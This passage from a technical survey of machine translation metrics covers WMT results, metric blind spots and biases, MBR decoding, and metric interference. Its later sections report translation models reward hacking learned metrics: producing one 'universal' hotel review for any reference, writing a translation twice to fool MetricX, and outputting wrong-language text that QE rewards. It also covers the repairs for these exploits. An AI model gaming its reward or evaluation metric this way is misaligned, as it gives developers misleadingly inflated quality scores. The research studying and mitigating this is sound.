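| COMET-22 | Learned | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | Learned, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Control that ignores the translation | Learned | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Language models were best at comparing systems, but BLEU beat COMET-22 and MetricX-25. CometKiwi barely beat a system-level control that predicts quality from the source alone. At the segment level, the three best evaluators were the untrained metrics chrF, YiSi-1 and BERTScore. The last two compare a translation with the reference using word vectors.

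The organisers had not expected COMET-22 to score below BLEU and could not fully explain it. To check whether soft pairwise accuracy was responsible, they repeated the analysis with ordinary pairwise accuracy, but the ranking hardly changed. They suspected the difficult texts, long segments and wider range of languages, which would all hurt COMET-22 more than BLEU because COMET-22 was trained mostly on ratings of single sentences in fewer languages. Part of the explanation is that some entrants had optimised their systems for learned metrics. Without those systems, COMET-22 rose to 0.770, level with BLEU.

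The 2022 advice therefore needs qualifying. The evidence for preferring COMET to BLEU is strong for well-covered languages and ordinary text, and the best of it comes from Microsoft's data on thousands of systems. For difficult text in many languages, the 2025 results support replacing BLEU with a strong language model, but not with COMET-22.

Lavie and colleagues also estimated how large a lead has to be before people would notice. A lead of 0.87 BLEU points has an 80% chance of being statistically significant by BLEU's resampling test, but the lead has to be 3.0 points for an 80% chance that human ratings also differ significantly. For COMET-22, on a 100-point scale, the corresponding leads are 0.4 and 1.7 points. A statistically significant gain in a metric, old or new, is thus often too small to show up in human ratings.

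### Where the new metrics fail

Large language models sometimes write in the wrong language or script, an error that older translation systems rarely made. In 2025, some systems produced standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in Latin instead of Cyrillic script. WMT's automatic filter missed these errors, so the systems went on to human evaluation.

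The organisers tested how well each evaluator could find catastrophic translations, those with a human score below 10 out of 100. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged translations that were catastrophic with the share of catastrophic translations that were flagged. A second human judge did the same task.

| Evaluator | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
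| Second human judge | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| CometKiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| BLEU | 80% | 39% | 18% |
| Control that ignores the translation | 76% | 18% | 8% |

The Arabic figures look high only because so many of the translations were catastrophic that a metric can score quite well by flagging nearly every one. CometKiwi did much better here than in the overall ranking, which suggests that a metric can be good at spotting catastrophic translations and poor at comparing decent systems. For Estonian, Icelandic and Russian, the second judge scored only 24%, 46% and 13%, about the same as the best programs, so we can learn little from this test about those languages.

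Tan and colleagues also built a test set of translations that begin faithfully and then continue with fluent but irrelevant text, and CometKiwi, MetricX and other QE metrics often gave them high scores. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) tested metrics on empty strings and on text in the wrong language or a mixture of languages. Some metrics gave unexpected scores even to the empty strings. Few such cases appear in the human ratings that learned metrics train on.

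Learned metrics have also picked up social biases. Filandrianos and colleagues used source texts that mention a person's occupation but not their gender, and compared the scores of two translations that differed only in grammatical gender. A fair metric would score both the same. Every metric in the analysis showed a statistically significant difference, ranging from under 4% to over 100% on a normalised scale. Most metrics scored the masculine version higher overall, but often scored the feminine one higher for nurses, midwives and cleaners.

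Learned metrics have a more basic problem with little-used languages, which have very few of the rated translations these metrics need. Li and colleagues collected 12,768 human ratings for 11 language pairs that include languages of sub-Saharan Africa. Most metrics had a rank correlation with the ratings below 0.4, and for Portuguese to Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, it was about 0.1. MetricX-25, with 12 billion parameters, did about as well as chrF, which only counts matching characters.

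### How much references still help

Two entrants in 2025 submitted versions of the same evaluator with and without a reference, which gives the cleanest comparison.

| Evaluator | System level, without reference | With reference | Segment level, without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.499 | 0.549 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.681 | 0.727 | 0.524 | 0.539 |

The reference helped modestly every time. It made the least difference to TASER's comparison of whole systems, perhaps because o3 can infer what a good translation would contain without it.

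A reference helps only if it is good, and by 2025 its quality was no longer certain. WMT's human judges rate the reference alongside the systems without treating it as the right answer. They ranked it first in five directions, including English to Estonian and English to Icelandic. But it came between 9th and 11th of 19 for English to Russian, and was also in the middle for English to Chinese and Czech to German. In those three directions the judges preferred several machine translations to the professional one, a stronger result than the parity Microsoft had claimed in 2018.

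Lavie and colleagues compared metrics in the translation directions with the best references and in those with the weakest. With weak references, average system-level agreement was 0.15 lower for BLEU and 0.04 lower for COMET-22, but up to 0.20 higher for several small language models that used no reference. Weak references probably explain BLEU's fall. The language models' gain may have another cause, because the directions with weak references involve Russian, Chinese and German, which these models handle much better than Estonian or Icelandic.

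### The 2026 results

WMT (2026) replaced references written from scratch with machine translations that people had corrected, or with references that software had produced. This could favour systems whose output resembles the machine text used for the references. The organisers also introduced a task in which a program must identify error-free translations, which a company could publish without a human check.

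*Hy-MT3* includes selected results from the WMT26 findings for eight translation directions, including Czech to German and English to Northern Sámi. A new segment-level statistic measures how closely the difference between a metric's scores for two translations follows the difference between their human scores.

| Evaluator | Uses a reference | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
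| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| BLEU on word fragments | Yes | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

Language models now lead at both levels without using a reference. Tencent's TransRubric, which runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 0.744 and 0.920, so its detailed list of criteria added almost nothing to a plain prompt. COMET-22 did worse than both overlap metrics at comparing systems, as it had in 2025, but slightly better than either on single segments. It is an old model, but many researchers still use it.

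The leading judges belong to companies that can change or withdraw them, which makes scores hard to reproduce later. Smaller open models may solve this. The WMT26 findings, as listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme, are subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, likewise found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters matched human rankings of systems more closely than traditional neural metrics did. With a single prompt, these models produce a score, a list of MQM errors and a corrected translation. A company can also run them on its own computers, without sending out confidential text.

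## Choosing among candidate translations with a learned metric

A learned metric can improve a translation system's output without retraining the system. The system produces many candidate translations of a sentence, and a program uses the metric to choose one. MERT used such lists only to set a few weights. Here the metric determines the translation of every new sentence, so each sentence is another chance to choose a candidate that the metric scores too highly.

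A translation system normally outputs the most probable translation that beam search can find, which is often not the best one. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a German sentence about an outbreak that came "mit Ansage", meaning that people could see it coming. Beam search produced the literal "with announcement". Two human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue", but the system gave their versions much lower probabilities than its own.

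### Reranking and MBR decoding

The simpler method is QE reranking, also called best-of-N selection. The program computes QE(x, y) for the source x and each of N candidates y, and keeps the candidate with the highest score. This takes N metric calls. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) treats N as a setting for how much computation to spend on a sentence.

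Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric that needs a reference, such as BLEURT or COMET. Nobody has written a reference for a new sentence, so the system's own candidates stand in for one. Let u(h, y) be the metric's score for candidate h when y serves as the reference. With M stand-ins y₁ to yₘ, MBR decoding chooses the candidate h with the highest value of

(1/M) Σⱼ u(h, yⱼ)

This average estimates the score that h would get against a human reference, assuming that the system's translations vary in roughly the same way as those of human translators. Risk means expected loss, as in minimum risk training, so the candidate with the highest expected score has the lowest risk.

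Suppose there are three candidates, and the metric gives these scores for each pair:

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | – | 0.55 |

A wins because it is the most similar to the others, even if the system assigns B the highest probability. Probability still has some influence, because the program usually draws candidates at random and a probable translation can come up several times. If B comes up twice, and identical translations score 1 against each other, A still wins with an average of 0.77 to B's 0.73. If B comes up three times, B wins by 0.80 to 0.78.

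MBR decoding takes a lot of computation because it needs N² metric calls when the same N candidates also serve as references. Freitag and colleagues drew 1,000 candidates per sentence, so they needed a million BLEURT scores to translate one sentence. For English to German, they kept most of the improvement in BLEURT over beam search when they scored the 1,000 candidates against only five randomly chosen stand-in references, which takes 5,000 calls.

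### Better translations with lower BLEU scores

To find out whether MBR decoding improves translations or only metric scores, Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors under MQM. The table gives their English-to-German results. BLEU and BLEURT compare each translation with a separate human reference.

| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT | MQM penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
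| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.14 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

Choosing translations with BLEURT lowered the MQM penalty by 18%, a significant improvement, while BLEU fell by almost nine points. Major terminology errors fell from 151 to 98, and major omissions from 18 to 7. BLEU fell because BLEURT often chose less common wording, and a developer who relied on BLEU would have rejected the better system.

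In the same table, BLEURT scored the MBR output well above the human translation, although the human translation had less than a quarter of the penalty. The MBR output was a real improvement, but BLEURT greatly overstated how large it was.

From German to English, choosing with BLEURT lowered the penalty from 0.35 to 0.27, which was not significant, and lowered BLEU from 33.1 to 28.4. The quality of the candidates also mattered. With the larger English-to-German network, MBR decoding raised professional translators' ratings from 4.47 to 4.67 on a scale from 0 to 6, but with a smaller network it lowered them from 4.31 to 3.55, even though BLEURT rose from 69.7 to 70.5.

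QE reranking did worse than beam search even with the larger network. The translators gave ratings of 4.05 and 3.44 to the translations selected using two versions of COMET's QE metric, and some of these translations were unrelated to the source. In QE reranking, a single mistaken score is enough for a bad candidate to be selected. MBR decoding has some protection against selecting unrelated sentences, because they seldom resemble the other candidates.

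Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the two methods and also tested a form of reranking that combines four QE metrics with the system's own probability for each candidate. They used MERT to find the weights that gave the highest COMET score on a development set. Their MQM figures are quality scores, so higher is better.

| Method | German: COMET | German: BLEU | German: MQM | Russian: COMET | Russian: BLEU | Russian: MQM |
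|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.580 | 36.0 | 95.7 | 0.536 | 23.9 | 79.8 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE alone | 0.601 | 29.8 | 93.5 | 0.621 | 20.3 | 76.3 |
| MBR with COMET | 0.636 | 33.0 | 94.4 | 0.624 | 23.7 | 83.7 |
| Reranking with tuned weights | 0.628 | 34.3 | 96.2 | 0.644 | 22.4 | 86.0 |
| Tuned reranking, then MBR | 0.642 | 34.2 | 95.4 | 0.674 | 23.2 | 86.8 |

All four methods raised COMET and lowered BLEU when translating from English into both languages, so neither metric could show which methods improved the translations. Only tuned reranking, with or without MBR afterwards, was significantly better than beam search, and only for Russian. Reranking with COMET-QE alone raised COMET but produced worse translations, increasing critical errors from 49 to 80 for Russian.

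### Wrong numbers and wrong names

MBR decoding can also test a metric, because it searches for candidates that the metric scores highly, and a person can then check them for mistakes. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) did this with COMET in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They drew 100 candidates for each sentence in German and English test sets and compared the translations selected using COMET with those selected using overlap metrics. COMET encodes each text separately, so they could run its large encoder once per sentence and only the small final network for each pair.

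The translations chosen with COMET more often contained wrong numbers and names. In one German sentence, a musician called Green left a band in 1970, but the translation chosen with COMET has 1980. Most of the candidates in such cases had the right number. In another sentence, the name of the Algerian president, Tebboune, became "Tebboene".

Amrhein and Sennrich then used a program to check every number in the output and reviewed the apparent errors by hand. They confirmed errors in 4.4% of the numbers when BLEU chose the translation, 4.6% with chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words), and 7.2% with the standard 2020 version of COMET. The share was 16.6% with a version of COMET trained to predict MQM scores, so training on the more reliable MQM ratings did not prevent the problem.

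To measure the weakness, the researchers changed one detail at a time in a correct translation and recorded how much its average COMET score against the 100 candidates fell. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.04 on average, changing a name by 0.07, and changing an ordinary noun by 0.23. To check whether this was because the candidates were poor references, the researchers also altered beam search translations and scored them against two human references. Changing a noun still lowered the score about five times as much as changing a number.

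They tried to repair COMET by retraining it. They took about 61,000 rated translations, put an error in a number or name in each, lowered its human score, and added the results to COMET's original training data. The table gives F1 scores for how well numbers and names in the chosen translations matched the source or reference. Automatic name matching is rough, and even a second human translation scored only 74% and 78% for names.

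| Method | Numbers, German to English | Numbers, English to German | Names, German to English | Names, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9% | 95.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9% | 91.4% | 65.1% | 62.5% |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2% | 93.4% | 67.6% | 62.4% |
| MBR with COMET | 90.3% | 89.1% | 65.3% | 54.2% |
| MBR with retrained COMET | 92.7% | 90.2% | 66.5% | 60.5% |

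Retraining COMET helped in every column, but COMET still never matched the better of the two overlap metrics. Amrhein and Sennrich suspected that its encoder represents different numbers, and different rare names, so similarly that a little extra training cannot easily separate them.

The retrained metric's correlation with human judgements at WMT stayed within 0.006 of its earlier value on average. The flaw and its partial repair therefore had little effect on the standard test of a metric. Beam search makes relatively few mistakes with numbers, so a metric that is insensitive to them can still rank beam search systems well. METEOR's weak penalty for padding had gone unnoticed for the same reason until developers tuned systems to it.

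### Learned metrics that share a bias

By 2024, developers commonly checked MBR output with a metric other than the one that had chosen it. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested whether this check was reliable. They generated 128 candidates per sentence with Google's language model Gemini 1.0 Pro, chose among them with many metrics, and used greedy decoding as the baseline. Professional raters marked errors in translations of 400 segments for each of six translation directions, including English–German and English–Hausa.

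The table includes MetricX, its QE version, and XCOMET-XXL, a large metric from the COMET family that was not used to choose any of these translations. The automatic scores are averages over 14 directions and the human penalties over six, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Method | MetricX penalty | XCOMET-XXL score | chrF score | Human MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 57.2 | 1.52 |
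| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 50.3 | 1.59 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 49.3 | 1.77 |
| MetricX-QE filter, then MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.6 | 50.7 | 1.53 |
| Mixed ensemble | 1.09 | 85.2 | 57.4 | 1.27 |
| Mixed ensemble without overlap metrics | 0.97 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 1.28 |

Choosing translations with MetricX cut the penalty by more than half according to MetricX itself, but human raters found no improvement. XCOMET-XXL also showed a clear gain, so using it as a seemingly independent check would have falsely confirmed the improvement. Reranking with MetricX-QE made the translations significantly worse, but both learned metrics in the table still scored them as better.

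The raters' error categories suggest that the problem was accuracy. MBR decoding with MetricX raised the accuracy penalty from 0.80 points to 0.98, though it reduced the penalty for style, terminology and local conventions from 0.43 to 0.30. In one Chinese sentence, a seller says that an item has not shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. Selection with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL produced a fluent translation in which the seller does not have the item in stock.

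These results conflict with the earlier finding that BLEURT improved on beam search. Kovacs and colleagues thought the difference came from better translation systems. Gemini's greedy output already had a lower penalty than the human references (1.52 against 1.80), and its fluency left little for a metric to improve. If they are right, the harm from a metric's bias now outweighs the benefit of choosing translations with it, at least when only one metric is used. They could not confirm this explanation, and only one rater judged each translation.

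An ensemble of different metrics did improve the translations. The program ranked the candidates under each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. This lowered the human penalty by about 16% compared with greedy decoding, a significant difference. The ensemble probably helped because a candidate that benefits from an error in one metric ranks poorly under others that do not share the error. In the seller example, COMET-22 and a version of CometKiwi scored the wrong translation lower than the greedy one.

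This works only if the ensemble's metrics differ from each other. Filtering with MetricX-QE and then choosing with MetricX, a closely related metric, did no better than greedy decoding. Filtering and choosing with a broader set of metrics reduced the penalty to 1.27, as low as with the best full ensemble. Filtering the candidates down to 32 first also leaves far fewer pairs to compare.

Another proposed fix keeps a single metric and removes noise from its scores. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) arrange the scores of all candidates against all stand-in references in a table. Singular value decomposition, a standard method from linear algebra, expresses this table as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by how much of the variation they account for. They keep only the largest patterns and average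 each candidate's smoothed scores. This raised the selected translations' scores on metrics not used to select them, particularly when the selection metric was neural.

Such gains are weak evidence of better translations, because many learned metrics scored MetricX's choices higher when the raters did not. The method also depends on the metric's errors being irregular. If COMET gives too little weight to numbers in every comparison, that bias may be part of the main pattern and remain after smoothing.

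### Metric interference

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) named the general problem "metric interference". It occurs when a metric helps produce a system's translations and the same metric, or a related one, then evaluates them. They called the interference direct when the metric chooses among finished translations, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when it affects the system's parameters through training.

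Data filtering is a common source of indirect interference. Developers use a QE metric to pick the best sentence pairs from a large collection and train only on those. Pombal and colleagues trained four versions of Gemma-2B, a small open language model, on 80,000 sentence pairs each from a pool of ten million. They picked one set at random and the others with three different QE metrics, which selected almost entirely different pairs. The table gives the English-to-Chinese results.

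| Training data | CometKiwi score | XCOMET-QE score | MetricX-QE penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 | 21.7 |
| Best by CometKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 | 26.2 |
| Best by XCOMET-QE | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 | 24.2 |
| Best by MetricX-QE | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 | 23.1 |

Each QE metric gave its best score to the model trained on data filtered with that metric, so a developer could not use these metrics to decide which filter was best. But all three filters beat random selection on every measure in the table, including BLEU, which was not used for filtering. Filtering therefore probably improved the translations, although the researchers did not have people rate them.

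MBR decoding caused much more disagreement between metrics. The researchers drew 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2, a language model that Unbabel built for translation. For English to Chinese, choosing with COMET raised COMET from 87.2 to 88.4, lowered BLEURT slightly and lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. Choosing with BLEURT raised BLEURT from 72.9 to 74.3 and lowered COMET slightly. Language models used as judges had the same problem. When Prometheus 2 chose Chinese-to-English translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET and chrF fell.

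Pombal and colleagues looked at individual translations because average scores cannot show how much of a rise in COMET is real. They first compared a large and a small version of Tower-v2, neither of which used a metric to choose its output. COMET and chrF changed in the same direction for more than 70% of the sentences. When they added COMET-based MBR decoding to the small version, COMET rose while chrF fell for about a third of the sentences. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost two points on average. Between ordinary systems, a lead that large would mean about a 95% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one.

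To check this against human judgement, they used ratings of English-to-Chinese translations from WMT 2024. They compared two strong systems, GPT-4 and a version of Tower-v2 that used COMET for MBR decoding, with the same four weaker ones. COMET scored Tower-v2 too high relative to the human ratings. Interference therefore weakens a metric's correlation with human judgement for the systems that used that metric. Fernandes and colleagues had shown the same thing for whole systems. In all four of their test settings, reranking with COMET-QE got higher COMET scores than beam search but lower human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

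Evaluating translations with a different metric from the one used to choose them prevents inflated scores only if the two metrics make independent mistakes. Learned metrics mostly do not, because developers train similar networks on much the same human ratings. COMET and BLEURT scores for individual translations had a correlation of 0.75. Pombal and colleagues found that choosing translations with BLEURT also inflated their COMET scores relative to chrF, though less than choosing them with COMET did.

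Recent research still has to work around the interference that arises when the same metric, or a related one, both chooses and evaluates translations. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) studied how many candidates a sentence needs. With one model, about 60% of sentences had achieved at least 95% of their possible gain at 128 candidates, while others kept improving as the number grew towards 1,024. For MBR decoding, they used COMET-22 both to choose the translations and to measure the gain, and they warned that interference might limit how far the results apply to other metrics. For reranking, they chose with CometKiwi and evaluated with COMET-22, which they considered a separate check. But the two metrics are closely related, so part of this gain could also come from shared errors.

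### Correcting the score afterwards

Overlap metrics are less closely related to COMET, but they are not a reliable check either, because their scores can fall whether or not translations improve. Choosing translations with BLEURT improved them but lowered BLEU, while choosing with MetricX lowered chrF without improving the translations. Pombal and colleagues therefore designed MintAdjust, which uses several metrics to estimate what the interfering metric's score would have been without interference.

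MintAdjust first scores translations from a system that did not use the interfering metric, here COMET. It scores them with COMET and four other metrics, then trains a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to predict the COMET score from the other four. For translations that COMET helped to choose, it predicts the COMET score from the same four metrics and uses the prediction in place of the real score. For example, suppose translations produced without COMET usually get a COMET score of 87 when they have a certain combination of chrF and MetricX scores. If a translation chosen with COMET has that combination but a COMET score of 89, MintAdjust lowers the score to about 87.

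This needs no human ratings, which is an advantage for new languages. But the other learned metrics' scores are also somewhat inflated, so the prediction can remove only part of the error.

Pombal and colleagues tested the method on 11 translation directions from WMT 2024. The table shows soft pairwise accuracy for pairs of systems that include the COMET-based version of Tower-v2, and separately for the pairs that compare it with three strong language models.

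| Evaluator | All pairs with Tower-v2 | Pairs with strong models |
|---|---|---|
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |

MintAdjust was best or joint best in five of the 11 directions, but its average advantage over uncorrected COMET was tiny. More importantly, MetricX and XCOMET did no better than COMET, even though COMET had chosen the translations. Switching to another learned metric would not have made the ranking more accurate.

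MintAdjust's accuracy for all pairs rose to 0.866 when the researchers trained it on the output of all the other systems and used only metrics that need a reference. Simply averaging the rescaled scores of those metrics gave 0.846, so most of the gain came from the choice of metrics. The researchers compared these versions on the same data they used to report the results, so the best figure may be partly luck.

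## Training systems with learned metrics as the reward

MBR decoding and reranking can only pick from translations that a system already produces. If a system writes a certain kind of nonsense once in 100,000 tries, a program that draws 128 candidates per sentence will find it about once in 800 sentences, however highly the metric scores it. Training removes this limit, because if the metric scores the nonsense highly, each round of training makes it more probable, and it then appears and is rewarded more often in the next round.

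*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used reranking in a loop. In each round, the system translates each source sentence eight times and trains on the version that a QE metric scores highest. The updated system then produces the translations for the next round, and the process repeats for ten or twenty rounds.

*Mending the Holes* compares one round of training with continued training. The researchers trained one copy of LLaMAX3, a multilingual language model, on the best of 32 of its own translations per sentence, and another by reinforcement learning, which drew fresh samples at every step. Over 1,414 translation directions, the average xCOMET score rose from 65.0 to 67.3 with one round and to 71.3 with reinforcement learning. The researchers had already repaired the reward; without the repairs, the model learned to exploit the metric's mistakes,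 which is known as reward hacking.

### One translation for every reference

*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* trained networks in six translation directions, first by likelihood and then by minimum risk training. It repeated the second stage with a different metric as the reward each time and recorded how the other metrics changed. The table shows the changes for English to German when the rewarded metric peaked. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

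| Metric used as reward | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +1% | +1% | +1% | +5% |
| COMET | −15% | −3% | +2% | +13% |
| UniTE | −32% | −12% | 0% | +3% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15% | −435% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | −80% | −574% |

UniTE, like COMET, learns from human ratings. BARTScore is not trained on ratings and scores a text by the probability that a language model called BART assigns to it.

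The network trained for BLEURT had largely stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same slightly garbled German hotel review, which praises the location and the helpful staff. For another 386, it produced the same review with one capital letter changed. The review scored 0.83 on BLEURT when the reference was "May the sunshine always be with you." and 0.90 when the reference was "a". The winning systems at WMT 2022 averaged 0.73 on the same version of BLEURT in four translation directions that He and colleagues examined. A text that scores well against any reference is called a "universal translation".

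BLEU counts matching words, so a text that shares few words with the reference can't score well. BLEURT also compares the output with a reference, but it scores the resemblance with a neural network, and minimum risk training has produced texts that the network scores highly even though they don't resemble the reference.

The German-to-English network trained for BARTScore often just repeated "Mallorca!". Training for BARTScore lowered the other metrics in all six translation directions. Training for BLEURT lowered them sharply only when translating from English, for example into German and Chinese. When translating into English, it raised COMET and UniTE. Even from English to German, COMET and UniTE rose at first. BLEURT peaked there after 5,750 training steps, compared with 550 for COMET, so a shorter test could have missed the collapse.

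The researchers traced the hotel review to the parallel corpus, which contains many sentences like "The room was clean and comfortable," so the network could easily produce such text. They suspected that BLEURT failed to penalise it because of the artificially altered sentences in BLEURT's own training data. They attributed the same failure in BARTScore to its design, since a metric based on a language model's probabilities tends to give higher scores to predictable text. These explanations fit the outputs, but the researchers did not test them by retraining without the reviews.

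They did test two remedies. One was to mix the minimum risk loss with ordinary likelihood:

L = λ × L(minimum risk) + (1 − λ) × L(likelihood)

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, the learned metrics rose and the overlap metrics stayed stable. The other remedy was to combine BLEURT with a second metric in the reward. Adding COMET raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5% each, and adding BERTScore also prevented the collapse.

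To check for repeated outputs, the researchers calculated the entropy of the translations, which is higher when there are more different sentences. It was 6.58 bits for the network trained for BLEURT alone, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. With either combination it was 11.55 bits, the same as for the human references and the maximum for 3,003 sentences, so the universal translations had disappeared. It is less certain that the translations were better, because the researchers judged them with other metrics, not human raters.

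### Rewards without a reference

A QE metric allows training on source-language text alone, which is useful for languages with few existing translations. He et al. needed only about 10,000 such sentences to train the language model LLaMA-2. But without a reference, a metric is even more likely to reward text that is not a translation.

In an example from He and colleagues, the QE metric scored the correct English translation of a Chinese heading, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", at 2.84. It scored a version with five invented rules added, such as "Never drink alone", at 5.60, and a version in German at 4.58. Such errors were rare early in training but could surge later. In three of four settings with this metric, the reward kept rising on the development set while BLEURT fell, which He and colleagues called overoptimisation.

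The worst case was NLLB, a multilingual translation model, trained on translation between Ukrainian, English and Czech. Its average BLEURT score on the test set fell from 59.4 to 41.4, largely because the model wrote in the wrong language. Yet its COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6, even though this version of COMET compares output with a reference translation. COMET resembles the QE metric used as the reward, and neither seems to penalize output in the wrong language, so a developer who relied on COMET to check the system would have missed the failure.

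The repair was to reject any candidate in the wrong language or with an implausible length relative to the source. The revised reward is

r⁺(x, y) = r(x, y) − P if the output fails either check, and r(x, y) otherwise

with P set to infinity, so a failing candidate can never beat one that passes. NLLB's BLEURT score then rose to 65.9 instead of falling to 41.4. For LLaMA-2 on the same languages, where training had gone well without the checks, they made almost no difference (69.5 against 69.6). He and colleagues warned that hallucinations can still pass both checks, and that language identification is unreliable for very rare languages.

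Two years later, *Mending the Holes* found similar problems with MetricX, a much stronger metric. In one example, the model was supposed to translate a sentence about USA Gymnastics into Chinese. On a scale from 0 to 25, MetricX gave a penalty of only 2.4 to a Korean translation, 3.1 to an English paraphrase, and 2.1 to a Chinese translation with an invented clause.

A very small language model learned to write its translation twice. MetricX works with or without a reference and takes all the texts joined as one input, so the second copy probably looked like a reference that the translation matched perfectly. The small model did this every time, but larger models did not.

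The researchers added two components to the reward. A language identification program gives wrong-language output the worst possible reward, −25. For other output, the reward is

r = −(MetricX penalty) + 20 × F1

where F1 measures how completely the words of the source and the translation correspond. An embedding model, which represents words from many languages as vectors, finds the matching words. Leaving out part of the source lowers F1, and so does adding words that match nothing in it.

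This repair let the system earn reward by copying source words, which match the source perfectly. In preliminary experiments, the language check did not reliably catch output that mixed two languages. The researchers therefore added a program that detects and masks the foreign parts before the reward program calculates F1.

The table shows each component's effect on LLaMAX3. The BLEU scores, computed on word fragments, and the xCOMET scores are averages for translation from seven selected languages. The reference translations averaged 62 tokens.

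| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, language check and word matching | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

xCOMET scores are near zero in the second row because the researchers gave wrong-language output the lowest possible score. Without this correction, xCOMET can miss the error too, and it gave the Korean translation of the gymnastics sentence 97.9 out of 100.

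The language check solved most of the problem, but the output was still too long and its BLEU score was lower than before training. Word matching corrected the length and raised BLEU, while xCOMET fell slightly. The researchers chose the weight of 20 because it gave the highest BLEU on the validation data, even though both learned metrics were higher with smaller weights. They trusted BLEU more because training had not optimised it directly. This is sensible, but BLEU is not neutral either, since it and word matching both encourage fairly literal translation.

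### Training on ranked pairs

Preference training uses a metric to rank translations in advance, so the system does not need to generate new ones during training. Xu and colleagues introduced a version for translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), or CPO. In their set-up, each source sentence has three translations: one by the system in training, one by GPT-4 and one by a person. A metric scores all three, and the program keeps the best (y⁺) and the worst (y⁻). The loss for each pair is

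L = −log σ(β log(p(y⁺ | x) / p(y⁻ | x))) − log p(y⁺ | x)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and β is usually 0.1. If the system gives both translations the same probability, the first term is 0.69, and it falls towards 0 as the better one becomes relatively more probable. The second term is ordinary likelihood training on the better translation. The first term can also fall when the system merely makes the worse translation less probable, even if the probability moves to outputs that the metric has never scored.

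In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) trained ALMA, a language model specialised for translation, on pairs ranked by a QE version of xCOMET and examined how this affected scores on other metrics. The table gives average scores for translation out of English.

| Training | xCOMET-QE | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
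| None | 91.9 | 81.2 | 49.5 |
| Likelihood on the best translation | 92.4 | 81.7 | 50.3 |
| CPO, all three sources | 92.8 | 83.6 | 47.7 |
| CPO without human translations | 92.4 | 82.0 | 50.7 |
| CPO, only the system's own translations | 92.7 | 82.9 | 49.0 |

CPO raised both learned metrics more than likelihood training did, but it lowered chrF. The human translations in the training data caused this drop, because chrF rose when the researchers removed them. Their effect was worse when the researchers used chrF to rank the pairs. A human reference always gets the highest chrF score because it matches itself exactly, so CPO always trained the system to prefer the human translation. After this training, chrF fell from 49.5 to 42.5, and from 58.5 to 45.3 for translation into English.

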